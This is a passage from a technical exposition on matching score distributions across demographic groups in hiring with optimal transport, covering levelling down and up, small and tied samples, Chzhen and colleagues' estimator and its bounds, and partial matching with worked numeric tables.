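The next table compares the targets in the pool of 80% A and 20% B. It assumes that each listed score stands for many applicants whose scores differ very slightly, so the pooled target can separate them.

| Target | Who moves | Average score | Selected at 0.55 | Decisions changed | Mean squared movement |
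|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own distribution (also the W1 barycenter) | B up | 0.620 | 60% | 4.8% | 0.0120 |
| B's own distribution | A down | 0.380 | 20% | 19.2% | 0.0480 |
| Pooled distribution | A down, B up | 0.572 | 52% | 7.7% | 0.0144 |
| W2 barycenter | A down, B up | 0.572 | 60% | 7.7% | 0.0096 |

Jiang and colleagues compared the pooled target with the Wasserstein-1 barycenter on four public datasets, because the pooled target needs only basic quantile functions. On census data with four groups defined by race and sex, they added up the average gaps in selection rates between pairs of groups. The total was 0.806 before adjustment, 0.042 with the barycenter and 0.059 with the pooled target. The pooled target left slightly more disparity on all four datasets but had the lower error rate on three. This can happen because the barycenter minimises changes to the model's decisions,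 and some of those changes correct mistakes. On this evidence, an employer loses little by using the simpler pooled target.

### The levelling-down objection

In three of the four rows of the table, group A's scores fall. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to fairness methods that reach equality in this way, which they call levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recounts that Derek Parfit and other philosophers had earlier argued that reducing inequality is not desirable if it requires bringing the better-off down to the level of the worse-off.

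Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers can flag more Black patients as high risk, though this causes some false alarms. When further improvement would reduce accuracy too much, they can still close the remaining gap by flagging fewer white patients. More white patients then go undiagnosed, and no Black patient is better off.

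They trace the problem to how developers choose among fair models. Demographic parity requires only that a model select the same share of each group, and that share can be anything from 0% to 100%. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets this requirement. Reversing a decision tends to reduce accuracy least when the model is least confident about it, and both groups contain such decisions. Raising only the lower group would mean reversing decisions the model is more confident about, which would reduce accuracy more.

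The squared cost behind the Wasserstein-2 barycenter works similarly. With equal groups, moving both halfway has a squared cost of 0.015, compared with 0.030 for raising B all the way to A. An employer that minimises squared cost will therefore always lower A's scores somewhat.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran example code from two widely used toolkits. When they enforced demographic parity with Fairlearn on census income data, the selection rate rose for women and fell for men. A method from IBM's AI Fairness 360 had the same effect on German credit data. They point out that fairness reports usually give only the gap between groups, so readers can't tell which groups ended up worse off. An employer can avoid this by reporting each group's average score and selection rate before and after the adjustment.

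### Raising the lower group instead

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum selection rate for every group, with no reward for reducing any group's rate. As they raised this minimum on the census data, women's selection rate climbed until it equalled men's, and then both rose together. This achieved parity without lowering men's rate, but it reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. They also tried a version that lost less accuracy. It raised women's rate only to the level ordinary parity would have given them and left men's rate unchanged, so part of the gap remained. *OxonFair* (2024) describes a software toolkit that lets developers combine a levelling-up constraint with demographic parity.

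Levelling up whole distributions means taking the highest score that any group has at each rank. Nobody's score falls, and in the example this target is A's distribution. How much the employer loses depends on how it measures the loss. In the pool of 80% A and 20% B, levelling up raises the mean squared change in scores from 0.0096 to 0.012, but it changes fewer decisions than any other target. The case for it is therefore strong when the lower-scoring group is a small minority.

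A higher score isn't always a benefit, though. Goethals and colleagues observe that a borrower who cannot repay a loan may go bankrupt. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) also points out that levelling up covers many criteria, because it does not specify which quantity has to stay above the minimum.

The answer changes if, for example, the quantity is accuracy. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) requires that no group's risk, meaning its expected prediction error, exceed what it was under the original model. If that model makes the best possible predictions, any change to a group's scores increases that group's squared error. Levelling up then leaves A's predictions unchanged but makes B's less accurate, and no target meets the requirement unless the distributions already coincide. Raising scores can also improve accuracy,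 but only where the original scores are wrong, for instance because they understate B's ability.

### When the number of places is fixed

The other reply is that someone has to lose when places are scarce. Goethals and colleagues, including Mittelstadt and Russell, accept the objection where resources are unlimited. But once a university has filled its places, it can admit more people from one group only by admitting fewer from another. In their view, levelling down here would mean deliberately leaving places empty.

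They prove that levelling up as far as possible then leads to equality. Suppose that every place is taken and that a group suffers less harm the more of its members are selected. Moving a place from a better-off group to the worst-off one reduces the greatest harm suffered by any group, and the employer can continue until the harms are equal. If the harm is rejection, the result is demographic parity, which the employer reaches by selecting the same top share of each group.

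This reply is consistent with Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection, which is to losses that do not help the disadvantaged group. A place that passes from one applicant to another does help someone. They accept that equality may require taking from the advantaged group when goods are scarce, citing American college sports, where most colleges could not afford to fund every team as generously as the leading men's teams. They complain that fairness methods typically do not account for how much there is to distribute.

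A rule that no group may fall below its current selection rate is unworkable when the number of places is fixed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, which would rule out levelling down. But if the baseline is the group's current selection rate, an employer with no places to add breaks the rule with every reallocation, because giving more places to one group means taking them from another.

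The number of places may also depend on the fairness measure. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced to comply with a legal settlement over how it delivers ads. In tests with real ads, the system reduced the disparities that the settlement measured, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads for opportunities. The settlement's metrics allowed this because they set no minimum for the total number of people reached.

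If an employer can add places, the number it needs is limited. Let r be the share of all applicants it selects now and g the disadvantaged group's share of the pool. The other group's selection rate is at most r/(1 − g), which it reaches if nobody from the disadvantaged group is selected. Goethals and colleagues conclude that raising the disadvantaged group to that rate requires additional places for at most gr/(1 − g) of the pool. For the pool with 20% from B, where the employer selects 52% at a threshold of 0.55, the limit is 0.2 × 0.52/0.8 = 13%. The employer would actually have to interview only another 8% of the pool, because B's selection rate is already 20% and needs to reach 60%.

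## Groups of different sizes, tied scores and interpolation

Pairing applicants one to one works only if the groups are the same size, which real groups rarely are. Suppose A still has applicants who score 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, but B has only three, with scores of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70. The employer again wants to raise B's scores to match A's distribution.

No rule that gives each applicant a single new score can do this exactly. B's three applicants can have at most three different scores, and A has five. Mapping A's applicants to B's scores fails too, because each of B's three scores would have to go to a third of A's applicants, and five people can't be split into three equal groups. If A had six applicants, two of them could take each of B's scores, but B's three applicants still couldn't reproduce six different ones. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* describes the general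 problem that a map sends each point to one destination and cannot split its weight, so for some pairs of distributions no valid map exists.

The employer can approximately match the distributions by splitting each applicant's weight among several neighbouring scores in A, or by drawing a continuous line through A's scores and reading off the values in between.

### Splitting each applicant's weight

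When two distributions have different numbers of points, as Kim and colleagues explain, the usual solution is the one Kantorovich proposed, which replaces the map with a plan that may divide one point among several. Each of B's applicants carries a third of the group's weight, and each of A's carries a fifth. Measured in fifteenths, that is five units for an applicant in B and three for an applicant in A. The employer starts with the lowest score in each group, places as many units as will fit, and moves up one group or the other whenever an applicant's units run out:

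| Score in B | Units placed on A's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 on 0.30, 2 on 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.40 | 1 on 0.50, 3 on 0.60, 1 on 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 2 on 0.80, 3 on 0.90 | 0.86 |

*An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) calls this the north-west corner solution, because if you lay it out as a grid with B's scores down the side and A's along the top, you start filling it in at the top left corner. Once both lists are sorted, it takes at most n + m steps for groups of n and m people, and no other plan has a lower total squared movement.

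Jiang and colleagues need the plan for a version of their method that works during training, and they give the shares as a formula. Repeating each of B's three scores five times and each of A's five scores three times gives two sorted lists of 15 entries. The share for any pair is the number of positions the two scores have in common, divided by 15. The applicant from B with 0.40 fills positions 6 to 10 and the applicant from A with 0.60 fills positions 7 to 9, so their share is 3/15.

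With a plan, the employer still has to decide which score each applicant gets, and one option is a lottery. The applicant with 0.40 would receive 0.50 with probability 1/5, 0.60 with probability 3/5 and 0.80 with probability 1/5. At a threshold of 0.75, this applicant passes one time in five and the applicant with 0.70 always passes, so the expected selection rate in B is 1.2 out of 3, or 40%, the same as in A. But whether the applicant with 0.40 gets an interview then depends on luck, which the employer may find hard to defend.

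The alternative is to give each applicant the average in the last column of the table. *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this and changes the scores of only part of a group.

If the target is the Wasserstein-2 barycenter instead of A's own distribution, applicants in both groups have target scores that need averaging. Each of the seven pairs of scores in the table gives one score in the barycenter. The applicant from A with 0.50 is in two pairs, one with B's 0.10 and one with B's 0.40, and so has two target scores to average.

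### How averaging narrows the spread

Averaging preserves A's mean but reduces its spread. The three new scores in B average 0.62, as A's five do, but they run from 0.38 to 0.86 instead of from 0.30 to 0.90. Their variance is 0.0384, compared with 0.0456 in A. The difference of 0.0072 is the mean of the variances within the table's three rows, which averaging removes. Those variances are 0.0096 in each of the first two rows and 0.0024 in the last.

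B's applicants therefore cannot reach the extremes of A's range. At a threshold of 0.88, the employer selects one of A's five applicants and nobody from B. At a threshold of 0.35, it rejects one applicant from A and nobody from B. If A had ten times as many people as B, B's best applicant would receive the average of A's ten best scores, so someone in A would outrank everyone in B unless all ten were tied. So averaging hurts the smaller group when an employer selects only the very best applicants, and helps it when the employer rejects only the very worst.

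The overall loss of spread shrinks quickly as B grows. If A is very large and its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each of B's n applicants receives the average of A's scores in a band of width 1/n, and the share of variance lost is 1/n². That is 11% for three applicants and 0.01% for 100. But even with 100 applicants, B's best applicant receives the average of A's top 1%.

### Interpolating the quantile function

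The other remedy is to interpolate between A's scores. The employer plots each score against its rank, joins neighbouring points with straight lines, and reads off the height of the line at each rank in B.

The first step is to choose a percentile rank for the person with the i-th lowest score in a group of n. The definition used so far gives i/n. A common alternative is (i − ½)/n, the midpoint between (i − 1)/n and i/n. Another is (i − 1)/(n − 1), which runs from 0 for the lowest person to 1 for the highest.

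With ranks of (i − ½)/n, A's scores have ranks 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and B's have ranks 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The rank 1/6 is a third of the way from 0.1 to 0.3, so B's lowest applicant receives a score a third of the way from 0.30 to 0.50, which is 0.37. The next table compares the conventions. Its last row uses the original quantile function, a step function that doesn't interpolate.

| Rule | New scores in B | Mean | Selected at 0.75 | Average gap over all thresholds |
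|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 of 3 | 22.0 points |
| Splitting and averaging | 0.38, 0.62, 0.86 | 0.62 | 1 of 3 | 7.2 points |
| Interpolation at (i − ½)/n | 0.37, 0.60, 0.87 | 0.61 | 1 of 3 | 6.7 points |
| Interpolation at (i − 1)/(n − 1) | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 of 3 | 6.0 points |
| Step quantile at i/n | 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.73 | 2 of 3 | 11.3 points |

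At a threshold of 0.75, the employer selects 40% of A and either 33% or 67% of B, depending on the convention. The employer can't select exactly 40% of B, because 40% of three people is 1.2 people.

No convention can close the average gap either. If each applicant in B gets a single score, the gap is smallest when that score is the median of the units in the applicant's row of the weight-splitting table. The medians are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, which leave a gap of 6 points. Interpolation at (i − 1)/(n − 1) gives the same three scores here, but it may not with other data.

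The step quantile does worst because i/n gives the smaller group higher ranks on average. The lowest of three people has a rank of 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the lowest of five. The average of i/n over a group of n people is ½ + 1/(2n), which is 0.67 for B and 0.60 for A. The step function then rounds up again, because it returns a score whose rank in A is at least the one requested. An employer that uses this convention with a group as small as B raises B's mean to 0.73, compared with 0.62 for A.

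Ranks of (i − 1)/(n − 1) average ½ in every group, but they give the best person in a small group the same rank as the best in a large one. If people are drawn at random from one population, the best of three has an average rank of 0.75 in that population and the best of five has 0.83. Treating them as equal exaggerates the spread of the smaller group, and the effect can be large if B has ten people and A has 1,000. Midpoint ranks also average ½, but they match the extremes of different-sized groups less closely. Wang and colleagues use a midpoint grid to store the adjusted scores in their method for approximate parity.

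The choice between i/n and (i − ½)/n matters much less in larger groups. For 100 people, the two differ by half a percentage point of rank, a tenth of the sampling error at the median.

### New scores between and beyond the stored ones

The employer fits the map on a reference sample but applies it to people whose scores may not occur in that sample. Suppose a new applicant from B scores 0.55. Two of the three stored scores are no higher, so the step definition gives this applicant a rank of 2/3, the same as the stored applicant with 0.40. Everyone in B who scores from 0.40 to just under 0.70 gets the same new score, so the employer can no longer tell from the new scores which of them the model originally scored higher.

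Liu and colleagues use linear interpolation to assign new values to scores that fall between stored scores, which preserves the order of the scores. For example, if the employer has used averaging, 0.40 becomes 0.62 and 0.70 becomes 0.86. A score of 0.55 is halfway between the two stored scores, so it becomes 0.74, which is halfway between 0.62 and 0.86.

A score outside the stored range has a neighbour on only one side, so Liu and colleagues use the value at the nearest boundary. Everyone in B who scores above 0.70 therefore receives 0.86. A new applicant from B with a score of 0.95 drops to 0.86, although the adjustment was supposed to raise B's scores. Extending the last line segment would avoid the drop but would give this applicant 1.06, which is impossible for a probability.

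New scores outside the stored range are common only when the sample is small. If the new person and the n stored people come from the same population and no scores are tied, each of the n + 1 people is equally likely to have the highest score. The new person therefore has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring above everyone stored, and a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside the range at either end. The latter chance is 50% for three stored people, 2% for 100 and 0.02% for 10,000. With 100 stored people in B, about 1% of new applicants from B end up tied at the top, as they would with 100 bins.

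### Tied and rounded scores

Differences in group size matter less as the groups grow, but ties remain. A vendor may round its scores to one decimal place, or the model may be a small decision tree, which gives everyone on the same branch the same score. In either case, a larger sample adds people at each score without adding more distinct scores.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model gives everyone in B a score of 0.40. All of B scores 0.40 or less, so everyone has a percentile rank of 1 and the step quantile raises them all to 0.90, the highest score in A. Splitting and averaging instead gives them all A's mean of 0.62. The employer would then select all of B and 60% of A at a threshold of 0.55, but nobody from B and 40% of A at 0.75. Any function of the score and the group label must treat all of B alike, because everyone in B has the same score and label.

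Breaking ties at random removes this obstacle. The employer adds a tiny random number to every score before ranking, so that no two people are tied and the members of B spread out evenly over A's distribution. Chzhen and colleagues draw the number uniformly between −σ and σ and suggest a σ of about 0.00001. If scores are rounded to two decimals, different scores are at least 0.01 apart, so noise this small affects only the order within ties.

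Even tiny noise can change a person's final score substantially. In the extreme case, two applicants from B with identical scores could receive 0.30 and 0.90. Chzhen and colleagues state that a very small σ does not harm accuracy, and support this with a theorem about the best possible predictions. But the theorem applies only when these predictions have a density within each group, which excludes a model whose true scores are heavily tied. The procedure also draws fresh noise for each new prediction, so an applicant who applies twice could get two different results. An employer that wants to avoid this randomness has to accept some disparity between the groups.

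### The procedure of Chzhen and colleagues

Chzhen and colleagues combine these steps into a complete procedure for matching to the Wasserstein-2 barycenter:

1. **Split.** Divide each group's reference sample at random into two equal halves, one for looking up scores and one for finding ranks.
2. **Add noise.** Add an independent random number between −σ and σ to every stored score.
3. **Sort.** Put each half in increasing order. The employer does this only once.
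4. **Rank the new person.** Add noise to the new score and find the share of the person's own group, in the ranking half, that scores the same or less.
5. **Look up.** Find the score at that rank in the look-up half of every group, using the step quantile, and average these scores with the groups' population shares as weights.

Suppose the reference sample has ten people from A and six from B. The look-up halves contain the five A scores and three B scores from the running example. B's ranking half contains 0.20, 0.35 and 0.65. A new applicant from B scores 0.55, which is higher than two of these three scores, so the applicant's rank is 2/3. At that rank, the step quantile is 0.80 in A and 0.40 in B. A and B make up 5/8 and 3/8 of the sample, so the new score is 5/8 × 0.80 + 3/8 × 0.40 = 0.65.

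The last step uses the same look-up table for both groups. If the people in the look-up halves are unusual, the final scores will be too high or too low, but for both groups alike, so disparity can come only from errors in the ranks. Because the ranks and the table come from different people, Chzhen and colleagues can treat the table as fixed when they analyze those errors.

The procedure takes little computation. Once a group's scores are sorted, the time needed to rank a new person grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, because each comparison with a stored score halves the part of the list left to search.

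### Two guarantees that hold for any model

Chzhen and colleagues prove two bounds on the remaining disparity. They assume that the people in the reference sample are drawn independently from the same population as the people the employer will score, but assume nothing about the shape of the score distributions or the quality of the model. In both bounds, N is the size of the smaller group's reference sample before the split.

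One bound averages over all the reference samples that the employer might have drawn. For any threshold, the probabilities that a new person from each group scores at or below it differ by at most

2/(N + 2),

and by nothing at all if the groups' samples are equal in size.

If n people and one newcomer come from the same population and no two are tied, the newcomer is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions among them. With three people in B's ranking half, a newcomer from B has a 1/4 chance each of outscoring none, one, two or all three. With five people in A's ranking half, a newcomer from A has a 1/6 chance of taking each of the six positions. If the samples are the same size, these probabilities are the same for both groups, so both have the same chance of reaching any score.

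When the groups differ in size, their possible ranks fall at different positions. For example, a newcomer to B has a rank of at most 0.35 if they outscore none or one of the three, which has a 50% chance. A newcomer to A has such a rank if they outscore none or one of the five, which has a 33% chance. The difference of 17 points is within the bound, which is 2/(6 + 2) = 25 points here.

Chzhen and colleagues acknowledge that this bound may surprise readers, since it guarantees perfect parity from a handful of people. It can do so only because it averages over the random choice of reference sample. If an employer tossed a coin to decide which group should get every interview, both groups would have the same chance before the toss, but one would end up with no interviews. Similarly, one reference sample may favour A and the next may favour B.

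An employer normally fits one map and keeps it, so it should care more about the other bound. This limits the largest gap at any threshold for a map fitted once, averaged over the maps that might result:

6/√(N + 1).

| People in the smaller group's reference sample | Bound averaged over samples | Bound on the largest gap for one map |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 60 points |
| 10,000 | 0.02 points | 6 points |

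A limit of 60 points guarantees almost nothing, but the bound could be tighter. The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, under which the largest error in a distribution estimated from n people averages at most √(π/(2n)). Each ranking half has at least N/2 people, so this is at most 1.77/√N per group. Chzhen and colleagues count each group's error twice, which would add up to 7.1/√N for the two groups, slightly more than the bound they state.

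The largest error needs to be counted only once, because a new person has an estimated rank of at most t exactly when they score below a certain stored person, whose true rank differs from t by no more than that error. The two groups together contribute at most 3.5/√N. The stated bound therefore holds, and the employer can replace it with 35 points for 100 people and 3.5 points for 10,000.

Other methods have guarantees with the same structure. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) studies a method that enforces parity only at selected levels. It proves a bound that depends on the number of people without outcome data, not on how well the model predicts, and finds that a finer grid of levels requires more people.

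These guarantees hold for any model, however inaccurate, so accuracy needs a separate result. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the fitted scores approach the best fair predictions as the samples grow, provided that the model approaches the best predictions and that each group's best predictions have a density bounded above and away from zero. Their result weights each group's sampling error by the group's share of the population, so a very small group hardly affects the average accuracy, even though it determines how much disparity may remain.

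### Why a perfect match leaves a gap on new people

Suppose the fitted map makes the groups' score distributions identical on the reference sample, and the threshold is the median of the target distribution. Applicants from B then pass if their original scores are above the median of B's reference sample. Exactly half of that sample passes, but the share of new applicants from B who pass will usually be somewhat different.

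The standard error of an estimated rank gives the typical size of the difference:

√(u(1 − u)/n),

where u is the true rank and n is the number of people used to estimate it. It follows from counting how many of n people fall below a given score, when each does so with probability u.

| Rank | Standard error for n = 100 | Standard error for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 points | 0.5 points |
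| 0.90 | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.99 | 1 point | 0.1 points |

The errors near the top are smaller in percentage points but larger relative to the share selected. With a sample of 100 people, an employer that aims to select half of B will typically select between 45% and 55%. If it aims for the top 1%, an error of one percentage point means it might select almost nobody or twice as many people as it intended.

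The error in the difference between the groups combines the errors of both. If each group has 100 people, the standard error of the difference at the median is √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points. Raising A's sample to 10,000 reduces this only to 5.0 points, because B's error stays the same. An employer that wants to reduce disparity should therefore collect more data on the smaller group.

The procedure of Chzhen and colleagues splits the sample, so with 100 people per group it estimates ranks from only 50. This raises the standard error at the median to 7.1 points for each group and to 10 points for the difference between them. The split provides the independence that their proof relies on.

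Jiang and colleagues ask how many people the employer needs. They consider the average distance between the groups' distributions and the barycenter, and find a sample size at which this distance is unlikely to be much greater in the population than in the sample. For two groups, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 112,000 people in the smallest group.

This is a worst-case figure, so an employer with fewer people may still get a usable estimate. By the standard-error formula, the estimated and true shares of a group below any given score differ by at most 1/(2√n) on average, which is 5 percentage points for 100 people. The expected difference averaged over all thresholds is therefore also at most 5 points.

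Part of the gap measured in a held-out test comes from the small size of the test groups. If the employer tests a perfect map on 100 new people from each group, the selection rates at the median will still typically differ by 7.1 points. An equal error from fitting the map raises the typical difference to 10 points. Testing on more people reduces only the error from the test.

A reported perfect match may also refer only to the fitted curves, before anyone has received a score. In an example from Wang and colleagues that predicts the logarithm of Californians' incomes, the largest distance between the score distributions of three racial groups fell to zero on the fitted curves, but only from 0.279 to 0.082 on held-out people. Matching curves don't guarantee matching scores, because each person's score also depends on an estimated rank. If the groups differ in size or contain tied scores,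 the match may not be exact even for the people used to fit the map.

The employer can make the gap worse by fitting the map on the people whose data trained the model. A model often fits its training data too closely, so its scores for those people may be distributed differently from its scores for others. *Fairness in Multi-Task Learning via Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023), which uses the same estimator with added noise, calls a separate sample essential for reaching the right level of fairness. If the developer has no spare data, it recommends holding back part of the training data and ignoring the outcomes. Fernandes Machado and colleagues allow users of EquiPy to fit the map on either training data or separate data. The stricter advice is safer, especially for flexible models, and the employer can follow it without holding back any training data if it has stored scores from past applicants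 who were not in that data.

Dividing the reference sample more finely also increases the error. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) matches groups separately within intervals of another variable, so that it compares only similar people. Narrower intervals make the comparison more precise but contain fewer people, and some may contain nobody from the smaller group. The paper therefore warns against fine divisions when samples are small or groups are unequal. If an employer with 100 people from B matched scores separately for ten kinds of job, it would have about ten people from B for each, and the standard error at the median would rise from 5 points to 16.

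## Matching the distributions only in part

An employer may accept some difference between the groups in return for scores that stay closer to the model's. The simplest way to arrange this is to average each person's original score x with the fully matched score T(x):

T_θ(x) = (1 − θ)x + θT(x).

The dial θ runs from 0, which leaves the scores alone, to 1, which matches them fully. Suppose the two groups are equally large and T maps both onto the Wasserstein-2 barycenter, whose score at each rank is the average of the two groups' scores:

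| Percentile rank | A, original | B, original | A, halfway | B, halfway | Both, fully matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.425 | 0.275 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.850 | 0.750 | 0.80 |

At θ = 0.5, the gap between the groups is half its original size at every rank, so W1 falls from 0.24 to 0.12 and W2 from 0.245 to 0.122. Everyone moves half as far as under full matching, so the mean squared movement is a quarter as large, 0.00375 instead of 0.015. In general, removing a share θ of the gap produces θ² of the mean squared movement under full matching. Removing the first half of the gap accounts for 25% of that movement, and removing the last tenth accounts for 19%.

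Partial matching has a disproportionately small penalty only because the penalty squares the score changes. If the employer instead counts how many of the model's decisions change at a random threshold, the penalty grows in proportion to θ. Full matching changes 12% of decisions in this pool, and matching halfway changes 6%.

Halving the average gap also doesn't halve the gap at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.52, the original scores select three applicants from A and one from B, and the halfway scores select three and two. At 0.65, both sets of scores select two from A and one from B. An employer with a fixed threshold should therefore choose θ by checking the selection rates at that threshold.

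Some papers define the parameter for partial matching differently. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses a parameter α and moves each distribution 1 − √α of the way to the barycenter. This leaves √α of the original distance and α of the original squared distance, so α = 0.25 means going halfway.

### The dial as a belief about bias

The idea goes back to the geometric repair of Feldman and colleagues (2015), who moved each feature value in a dataset part of the way towards a median of the groups' distributions before training. In *Matching Code and Law*, Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017) describe that work as probably the closest to their own. Their method adjusts finished scores instead of features and uses the Wasserstein-2 barycenter instead of the median.

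They interpret θ using two assumptions that Friedler and colleagues described in 2016. Under "what you see is what you get", the scores reflect people's real qualities and need no correction, so θ is 0. Under "we're all equal", every difference between the groups' distributions comes from bias or faulty measurement, so θ is 1. A value in between represents the belief that bias explains part of the difference.

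Simple algebra supports this reading when accuracy is the aim. Suppose the best possible prediction for each person lies a share β of the way from the model's score to the fully matched one. If C is the mean squared movement under full matching, then the extra squared error of the partly matched score is

C(θ − β)².

The most accurate setting is θ = β. If bias accounts for half of the gap, matching the distributions halfway gives the best predictions, and the original and fully matched scores are equally inaccurate. The θ² rule is the special case β = 0, in which the model's original scores were already the best available. To estimate β, however, the employer needs outcome records free of the bias, and it often has none.

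Zehlike and colleagues also measure how much a map distorts the differences between members of the same group. For two people from one group, they take the difference between the new scores, subtract the difference between the old ones, square the result, halve it and average over all pairs. This equals the variance of the movements within the group. Under full matching in the table above, A's scores move by 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10. The mean squared movement is 0.015, but the variance is only 0.0006, because the scores all move by similar amounts. Partial matching also reduces this distortion to θ² times its value under full matching.

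### A separate dial for each group

The method of Zehlike and colleagues allows a different θ for each group. They recommend this for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, for whom a decision maker may want to match the distributions more closely.

With two groups whose scores at some rank differ by d, the gap that remains is

d(1 − p_B θ_A − p_A θ_B).

If the employer sets θ_A = 0 and θ_B = 1, A's scores stay the same and B's move all the way to the barycenter. In a pool of 80% A and 20% B, this removes 80% of the gap without lowering anyone's score. If the groups are equally large, it removes only half. Setting θ separately for each group therefore partly answers the levelling-down objection, and it works best when the lower-scoring group is a small minority.

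Zehlike and colleagues warn that a high θ can hurt the group it is meant to help. If a usually disadvantaged group scores above the barycenter, the map lowers its scores. They therefore advise checking each group's original scores before choosing θ. They also caution that the method works poorly for small groups and for groups whose scores vary little. This limits its use for overlapping disadvantages, since five yes-or-no characteristics divide people into as many as 32 groups, some of which may be tiny.

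### Setting a limit on the gap

Instead of choosing θ, the employer can choose the largest gap it will tolerate and look for the cheapest adjustment that respects this limit. Wang and colleagues solve this problem for two groups and squared cost. At each rank, let M be the weighted average of the two groups' scores and D the gap between them, and let M′ and D′ be the same quantities after the adjustment. The weighted squared movement at that rank is

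(M − M′)² + p_A p_B(D − D′)².

Changing the weighted average increases the first term without reducing the gap, so the best adjustment keeps the average fixed. The employer then only needs to choose new gaps D′ as close as possible to the old ones within the limit. The new scores are M + p_B D′ in group A and M − p_A D′ in group B.

The same identity gives the added loss from using a separate θ for each group. In the 80/20 pool, setting θ_A = 0 and θ_B = 1 gives a loss of 0.0077, while a common θ of 0.8 leaves the same gaps with a loss of 0.0061. The difference arises because the separate settings raise the average score.

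The best new gaps depend on how the employer measures distance:

- **A limit on W2**, the root mean square gap, multiplies every gap by the same factor. This is the simple dial again.
- **A limit on W1**, the average gap, subtracts the same amount from every gap and sets any gap smaller than that amount to zero. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding.
- **A limit on W∞**, the largest gap at any rank, cuts larger gaps down to the limit and leaves the others unchanged. This is clipping.

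The original gaps are 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the employer sets each limit at half the original distance:

| Limit | Gaps that remain | Average gap | Largest gap | Share of full squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2 ≤ 0.122 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 25% |
| W1 ≤ 0.12 | 0.08, 0.18, 0.08, 0.18, 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 24% |
| W∞ ≤ 0.15 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 17.5% |

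Clipping changes the scores least here because it leaves a larger average gap than the other two rules. The rules differ more at other limits. With W1 ≤ 0.04, soft-thresholding subtracts 0.2 from every gap, which removes three of the gaps completely and leaves 0.1 at the other two ranks. With W∞ ≤ 0.2, clipping changes only the two gaps of 0.3.

A limit on W1 suits an employer who doesn't know which threshold it will use, because W1 equals the average gap in selection rates over all thresholds. A limit on W∞ is easier to explain to applicants, because it means that nobody's score differs from their counterpart's in the other group by more than a stated amount. Neither limit controls the gap in selection rates at a particular threshold. If everyone in A scores 0.56 and everyone in B scores 0.54, both distances are 0.02, but a threshold of 0.55 selects everyone in A and nobody in B.

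All three rules preserve the order within each group. From one rank to a higher one, the new gap changes in the same direction as the old gap and by no more. If the scores in A and B rise by a and b between the two ranks, the old gap changes by a − b, so neither gap can fall by more than b. The new score in A therefore rises by at least p_A a + p_B b − p_B b = p_A a, which is never negative. The same argument works for B.

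With three or more groups, Wang and colleagues limit the distance between every pair of groups' score distributions. For W∞, they find the best interval of the permitted width at each rank and clip every group's score at that rank into it, then sort each group's new scores if any are out of order. W1 and W2 need a numerical search because the limit applies to all ranks together. A simpler option is to keep every group within half the permitted distance of the barycenter. This keeps every pair within the limit, but may move some scores further than necessary.

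### What a half-measure cost in simulations

Wang and colleagues simulated 2,000 people at a time, split evenly between two groups. The outcome depended on three of five correlated features, two of which had coefficients that differed between the groups, and the intercept was 1 in one group and 3 in the other. In a second design, they added another 3 to the outcome for some members of the higher-scoring group, which widened the gap mainly among high scorers. They trained random forests on 40% of the data, fitted the map on 30% and tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times.

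In the first design, halving the permitted W2 distance removed almost half of the gap on held-out people. It added about a quarter of the squared error that full matching added, as the θ² rule predicts. The second design gave the same pattern.

| Distance limited to half | Squared error, first design | Squared error, second design |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1.56 | 1.72 |
| W2 | 1.55 | 1.75 |
| W∞ | 1.39 | 1.42 |

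Halving the largest gap is a weaker requirement than halving the average gap, so the low errors in the last row don't show that clipping is the better rule. In one representative run of the second design, clipping left about 62% of ranks untouched and mainly changed the scores of high scorers. The differences between W1 and W2 are too small and inconsistent to favour either.

Another simulation had 3,000 people in three groups, with shares of 20%, 30% and 50% and intercepts of 1, 3 and 5. The squared error was 3.67 with full matching, 1.78 with half the original tolerance and 1.14 at the loosest setting, so using half the tolerance avoided about 75% of the error that full matching added. At that setting, only the distance between the lowest and highest groups reached the limit, because the middle group was already close enough to both.

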